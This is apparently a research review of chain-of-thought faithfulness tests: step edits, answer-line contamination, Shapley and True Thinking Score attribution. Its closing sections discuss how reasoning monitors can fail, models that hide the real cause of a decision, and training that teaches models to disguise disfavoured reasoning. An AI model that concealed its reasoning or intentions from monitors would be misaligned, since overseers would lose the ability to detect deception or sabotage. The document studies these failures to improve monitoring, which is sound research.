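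Automatic warnings need calibration. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a patched vector if its distance from the natural average exceeds 2, measured relative to the natural spread in each direction. This default seems far too strict for vectors with many dimensions. With 100 dimensions and a normal distribution, a typical natural vector has a distance of about 10, so it would be flagged.

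Making activations look natural also doesn't guarantee natural behaviour. Im and colleagues trained one module to reproduce the activations that a different prompt would cause, and another to reproduce the resulting next-token probabilities. In a DeepSeek model, the first module matched the activations better but recovered only 20.4 per cent of the change in probabilities, while the second recovered 47.8 per cent.

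### Why free prose rarely allows a prediction

To predict a result, an experimenter needs a rule that turns the changed step into a new answer. Most sentences in free prose have no such rule. "Let me convert the number to decimal first" doesn't imply any particular total, and removing a sentence about survival doesn't imply a particular decision about blackmail. Zhu and colleagues used only artificial tasks because intermediate results are hard to identify in standard mathematics datasets. Tan used a standard dataset, but had to construct a separate causal model for each language model's solution to each of the 27 problems.

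Editing a step may have no visible effect, even if the step has a computable value, because the model can often recover the answer from other steps or from the question. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports that replacing a single step with filler text, or replacing its activations with an average from other contexts, rarely made a meaningful difference.

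Edits to free prose can still test a weaker prediction. For example, a doubt about leading zeros should lead the model to recheck the first digit more often than a doubt about the multiplication does. Confirming this would be less convincing than getting an answer of 273 in the raspberry problem, because rechecking has many possible causes. But general disruption would be less likely to produce that specific difference than to change the answer in some way.

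## What unclean edits do to faithfulness tests

Most faithfulness tests only count how often an edit changes the answer, without predicting a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four tests of this kind, which later researchers have adapted and criticised.

### Four tests from 2023

The tests used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. Each test is designed to rule out one way reasoning can be unfaithful, not to prove that it is faithful. The last column applies the five criteria for a clean replacement.

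| Test | What the researchers do | What they infer | Criterion left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early answering** | Cut the reasoning after each sentence and ask for the answer | If the answer is already the final one, the rest is post-hoc (written after the conclusion was fixed) | Isolation |
| **Added mistakes** | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | If the answer stays the same, the model is probably ignoring its reasoning | Unchanged processing |
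| **Paraphrasing** | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | If accuracy holds, the exact wording carries no hidden information | Successful change |
| **Filler text** | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | If accuracy doesn't rise, extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of reasoning | Unchanged processing |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time in algebra, but less than 10 per cent on three science tasks. Ranking the tasks by the effect of added mistakes gave nearly the same order. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and dots did not improve it.

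Early answering does not isolate a single reasoning step, because cutting the text removes everything after the cut, including any statement of the answer. In a published algebra example, the last sentence of the reasoning is "The correct answer is choice (D)". The model's early answers in algebra seldom matched its final ones until the last two sentences. The decisive calculation may have come late, or the model may have relied on the stated letter.

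The same algebra problem shows how adding a mistake can give a misleading test result. In an imaginary country, 30 per cent of people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 per cent. The edit changed 24 to 20, and the model correctly calculated 6 per cent. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the closest option, but 7.2 is closer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have counted it as ignoring its reasoning even though it had followed the mistake.

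The paraphrases may have changed too little. One of them only drops the comma from the sentence "Light waves are electromagnetic, while sound waves are not", so any information hidden in its wording would survive. With the dots, accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, possibly because the model had rarely seen such text in training. A model that can't use dots might still do hidden computation while writing ordinary words.

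Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of the reasoning so that a stated answer wouldn't spoil the test. The model nearly always states its answer near the end, and would have repeated it if they had paraphrased that part too.

### The answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much a stated answer can distort this kind of test. The main experiments use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions that end in a line such as "The answer is 24." A program corrupted only the first, middle or last third of a solution, for example by swapping plus for minus or adding one to numbers. Garcia then gave a model the problem and the complete altered solution, and asked for the answer.

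For Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, corrupting the last third cut accuracy by 0.760, from 0.970 to 0.210, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not reduce it. Once Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third cut accuracy by only 0.040, and the largest drop (0.063) came from the middle. A researcher who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the important reasoning happens at the end. Garcia describes the comparison as using 300 matched problems, although the detailed results list the 0.760 drop under a run of 100. The difference between the 0.760 and 0.040 drops is far too large for the sample size to explain.

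Removing the answer line can itself be an unclean edit. In some runs, Garcia replaced the line with the placeholder "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", and Qwen 2.5-7B then gave an answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems. With a more neutral placeholder, its accuracy was still only 0.273, against 0.606 in the original format. Garcia therefore gives more weight to the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On those, corrupting the last third cut accuracy by 0.974 with the answer line and by 0.105 without it.

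Garcia also crossed right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines:

| Accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the reasoning lowers the score by only 5 points when the answer line is right, but by 38 points when the answer line is wrong. A test that leaves the right answer in the text would therefore greatly understate how much the model can get from the reasoning.

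In the upper right cell, the reasoning is correct but the last line gives a wrong answer. Garcia ran this experiment on models of several sizes, and the table shows how often they gave that answer. Some runs used a more forceful last line.

| Model | Standard prompts | More forceful last line |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5-3B** | – | 63% |
| **Qwen 2.5-7B** | 59% | 100% |
| **Mistral-7B** | – | 98% |
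| **R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 98% | – |
| **Phi-4 (14B)** | 30% | – |
| **Qwen 2.5-14B** | 6% | – |
| **Qwen 2.5-32B** | 1% | – |

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the effect nearly disappears as the models get larger. Two models with 7 billion parameters differ by 39 points on the standard prompts, so size isn't the only factor. The results also depend on the wording and position of the last line. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2 per cent of the time.

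These results don't show that small models ignore their reasoning when they solve a problem. Garcia also had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions and asked for the answer after each step. The model was right 1.5 per cent of the time from the question alone, 14 per cent after two steps, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent after the whole solution. The steps evidently helped it reach an answer, and once they have, copying the last line is a sensible way to report the result.

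A step affects the final answer mainly through the answer line. Corrupting the step but leaving that line unchanged therefore measures only the step's direct effect, which may be close to zero. If the model rewrites everything after the corrupted step, the experiment measures the total effect.

Garcia's criticism applies to mistakes in the final sentence and probably to early answering, but not to most of the added-mistakes results of Lanham and colleagues. Garcia presents one comparison as a replication of their protocol, but they used different problems. In their added-mistakes test, they also discarded the text after each mistake, so the model wrote a new answer line.

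Garcia proposes three controls for tests that corrupt reasoning:

1. **Question only.** Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If accuracy is not significantly lower, the model may not need the reasoning, and the test can't show which parts it uses.
2. **Description of format.** Record where the reasoning states the answer, and treat a fixed position as a possible source of error.
3. **Sweep of all positions.** Corrupt the first, middle and last thirds separately and report all the results.

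The first control is the most widely useful. The other two can suggest that a stated answer is responsible, but confirming this requires repeating the sweep without the answer line, as Garcia also recommends. A sweep that corrupts one part at a time can't detect information that appears in several parts.

### When no single step matters

The results for Qwen 2.5-32B show how serious that last limitation is. The model solved every problem when given the full solution without an answer line, and 30 per cent from the question alone. The full solution therefore raised accuracy by 70 percentage points, yet corrupting any third of it lowered accuracy by at most two points.

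Studies of single steps find the same pattern. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deletes one step at a time from the reasoning of four models on competition mathematics. At every difficulty level, more than 90 per cent of steps could be deleted individually without changing the answer a judge produced from the remaining steps. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleting or paraphrasing a single step had as little effect as replacing it with filler text. Since a paraphrase keeps the content and a deletion removes it, a test that gives similar results for both reveals little about how the model uses that content.

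Suppose an experimenter changes a stated total from 20 to 23 and the model's answers stay the same. This null result has three possible explanations. The model may not have used the total. It may have used the total but also drawn the same information from another sentence or from the question. Or it may have detected the wrong total and corrected it. Only the first explanation supports the conclusion that the step was unnecessary.

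Gao's 2023 post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* describes an experiment in which the first explanation is hard to separate from the others. Gao changed a random number in GPT-4's reasoning by at most three, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. On problems it had originally solved, GPT-4 still gave the right answer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the weaker GPT-3.5. Even on problems that GPT-4 could solve only with written reasoning, it was right 65 per cent of the time, so a question-only control would not have accounted for the result. Gao suggests that the model may correct such errors as if they were typos, or may compute the result internally.

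The estimated importance of a step also depends on whether the model rewrites the later text. Deleting a step leaves its consequences in that text unless the model rewrites it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* replaces a step with an incompatible one and has the model rewrite everything after it. On ten questions, the average necessity of the steps was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't directly comparable with the finding that over 90 per cent of steps are dispensable, because the models and measures differ.

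Researchers can't easily infer how much redundancy there is from null results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) argues that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, removing a step disrupts at most 1/k of them. It therefore takes a finding that 37 per cent of steps were necessary as a sign of about three routes. But if each route is sufficient, disrupting one of three should never change the answer, so no step should appear necessary. The 1/k rule would fit a model that picks one route at random and depends on it completely.

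A better approach is to remove steps in groups. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* first cuts each chain at the earliest point where the model can reliably give the right answer, then removes as many of the remaining steps as possible while preserving that answer. The smallest sets it found averaged 18 to 31 per cent of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. Together, the steps in each set are enough for the model to give the right answer, although most single steps look dispensable when the others are present.

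That study also takes two of the precautions that Garcia's results call for. It uses only problems that the model usually fails without reasoning, and it removes steps that state the answer or are enough by themselves to produce it. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the second precaution reduced one dataset from 2,808 correctly solved problems to 938 because the remaining steps no longer reliably led to the right answer, so forced answers evidently depend heavily on stated results.

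### Dividing the credit among steps

Gao proposes dealing with redundant information by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's achievement among its members. Each member's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the group, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose three sentences each state a total of 20, and the model answers with the majority value. Changing any one of them doesn't change the answer, so a single-step test gives all three a score of zero. Their Shapley values come from blanking out all three numbers and restoring them one at a time in random order. The answer becomes 20 when the second number is restored. Each sentence is equally likely to be second, so each gets a value of 1/3.

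Gao applied this to the numbers in an example chain and used entropy to measure how widely the credit for each number spread over earlier ones. The entropy was 0.80 nats for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. If this pattern holds beyond one example, single-step tests will miss more in stronger models.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because ten numbers have 1,024 combinations of present and absent, and twenty have over a million. Sampling random orders reduces the work, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* offers an alternative whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of units. Gao also replaced the missing numbers with underscores, which makes the text unusual, and warns that the values may not match how information actually flows in the model. The values share a weakness with Garcia's corruption test, because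 in a finished text most of the credit can go to the last statement of a result and very little to the calculation that produced it.

The True Thinking Score that Zhao and colleagues use to separate "true" from "decorative" steps is closely related. Let s be the step, C all the steps before it, and y the model's final answer. A prime marks a version with altered numbers. The score combines two effects:

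necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Without the absolute values, this is exactly the Shapley value of s in a game with two players, the step and everything before it.

The necessity test detects steps that work together with earlier ones, and the sufficiency test detects steps that provide another way to reach the answer. In a hypothetical example, a step confirms a result by another method. With the earlier steps intact, the probability of the final answer is 0.95 with this step and 0.94 with an altered one. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.01 + 0.70), or about 0.36. The necessity test alone would give 0.01, and the step would be wrongly classed as decorative.

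On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, 6.4 per cent of the steps by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored above 0.3 and 2.3 per cent above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that only a handful of steps drive the answer. The higher threshold exaggerates how few there are, because a step must score more than 0.4 on both tests to exceed it. A step that matters only as a second route has a necessity of zero, so it can't score more than 0.5, and neither can a step that matters only in combination with the others. The threshold therefore excludes many of the steps that the second test was designed to detect.

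High scores are ambiguous too. A sentence that merely states the answer could score highly on both tests, since a model that must answer immediately may copy it. Later steps score higher on average, and such copying might be part of the reason.

The score seems to capture something real about how the model works. Zhao and colleagues used it to find a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In cases where the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, they added this direction to its activations at that step. On one set of competition problems, this made 55.0 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 4.0 per cent for a random direction of the same size. This suggests that the model began to use the altered numbers, but the evidence would be stronger if they had counted only the wrong answers that those numbers imply.

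### How each contamination shifts the verdict

A test that counts changed answers can make a step look more influential than it is (marked "used" in the table) or less influential than it is (marked "unused"). The table gives the usual direction of the error, but there can be exceptions.

| Contamination | Usual push on the verdict | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed edit:** the model gives the new text less weight | Unused | Impose attention patterns from unedited runs and see whether the step's influence returns |
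| **Repair:** the model corrects or works around the change | Unused | Read the continuations, and compare the rate of corrections with that in unedited rollouts |
| **Leaked answer:** the text states the result elsewhere | Used for the step that states it, unused for the others | Remove the answer line and repeat the test at every position |
| **Changed style:** the new step differs in tone, length or expressed doubt | Used | Compare with a paraphrase that makes a similar amount of change |
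| **Changed topic:** the new step brings in another method or subject | Used | Write a replacement on the original topic that changes only the target, and count only the answer it implies |
| **Incomplete change:** part of the old content remains | Unused | Extract the target from the new step, and change every other copy |

Incomplete changes can also occur in activations, which may be why patching appeared to show less reliance on written steps than text edits did.

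In the 2023 paraphrasing test, a change in the answers counts as evidence against faithfulness, which is the reverse of the usual reading. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased reasoning and removed its expressions of doubt, accuracy fell. Someone running the paraphrasing test might have concluded from such a drop that the models hide information in their wording, even though a reader could see the doubts in the original reasoning.

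Contaminations that push in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose that replacing the total in a reasoning step would shift the answers by 30 percentage points if the model processed the new total normally. The model corrects the edit in half of the chains, which reduces the effect to 15 points, but the replacement also sounds more confident than the original, which adds 15 points back. The experimenter observes the correct effect of 30 points, but only by accident, and the match would probably disappear with another wording or model.

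### Influence without an honest account

Even a perfectly clean replacement measures only whether a step influences the answer. Faithfulness also requires the written reasoning to reflect the process that produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues largely equate influence with faithfulness, since they call a step faithful if it has a genuine causal effect.

Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of the applicant's name, but writes "This candidate has too little experience." An experimenter changes the sentence to "This candidate has plenty of experience", and the model now recommends an interview. The edit could meet all five criteria, and the sentence clearly influences the decision. But the model wrote the original sentence because of the name, which the sentence doesn't mention.

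In Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints about the answer, the sentences that pushed the model towards the hinted answer never mentioned the hint. They influenced the answer but left out an important part of the explanation.

An edit can also leave the answer unchanged when the written reasoning is faithful. A model may already have determined that 5! is 120 when it writes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. Changing the written product might then have no effect on its answer, even if the text accurately describes a calculation the model performed internally. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. They also acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

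To detect the hidden reason in the hiring example, an experimenter needs to change the applicant's name and let the model reason again from the start. If the decision changes and the reasoning never mentions the name, the reasoning leaves out a cause of the decision. Replacing a reasoning step can then show how the name affects the decision, but it couldn't have revealed that the name was a cause.

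### What imperfect tests can do for monitoring

There is a good case for using these tests despite their flaws. When researchers apply the same edit to the same model on two tasks, many of the contaminations will be similar, so a large difference in results between the tasks may still be meaningful. Errors also matter less when we know which way they bias the results. If a model could have repaired an altered step but instead follows it to the answer that step implies, that is strong evidence that the model used the step.

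A monitor may also be able to use sentences that have no influence on what the model does, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. "I should keep this from the user" could be an excellent warning sign even if deleting it would not change the model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues argue that such decorative steps undermine the monitoring of a model's reasoning, but this doesn't follow. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* suggests that a small core of steps may be a better target for monitoring. That seems risky, because a sentence that reveals a bad intention might not be among the steps the model needs for its answer.

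A barometer reading is informative only while air pressure controls it, and written reasoning could fail in a similar way. Lanham and colleagues mention that training might push models to disguise reasoning that evaluators dislike. The text could then stop reflecting the model's intentions while still influencing its answers, and replacement tests would not detect this. Gao likewise cautions that Shapley attribution would not be sufficient for deceptive models, or as a target for training.

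Comparisons between models are especially unreliable because the size of each contamination varies from model to model. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. They suggest that people who need faithful explanations may have to choose a less capable model. But a capable model can often get the answer without the reasoning, so this comparison measures how much a model needs its reasoning, not how accurately that reasoning describes what the model does. A developer who followed the advice could give up capability without getting more faithful explanations.

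The case against using these tests to certify a model therefore seems stronger than the case for it. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while a safety monitor looks for behavior such as deception and sabotage. The tests are more useful for finding tasks on which a particular model doesn't need its written reasoning, since that reasoning may give a monitor less information. Developers can test a monitor more directly by giving it reasoning from runs in which they know the model misbehaved and counting how many it flags.
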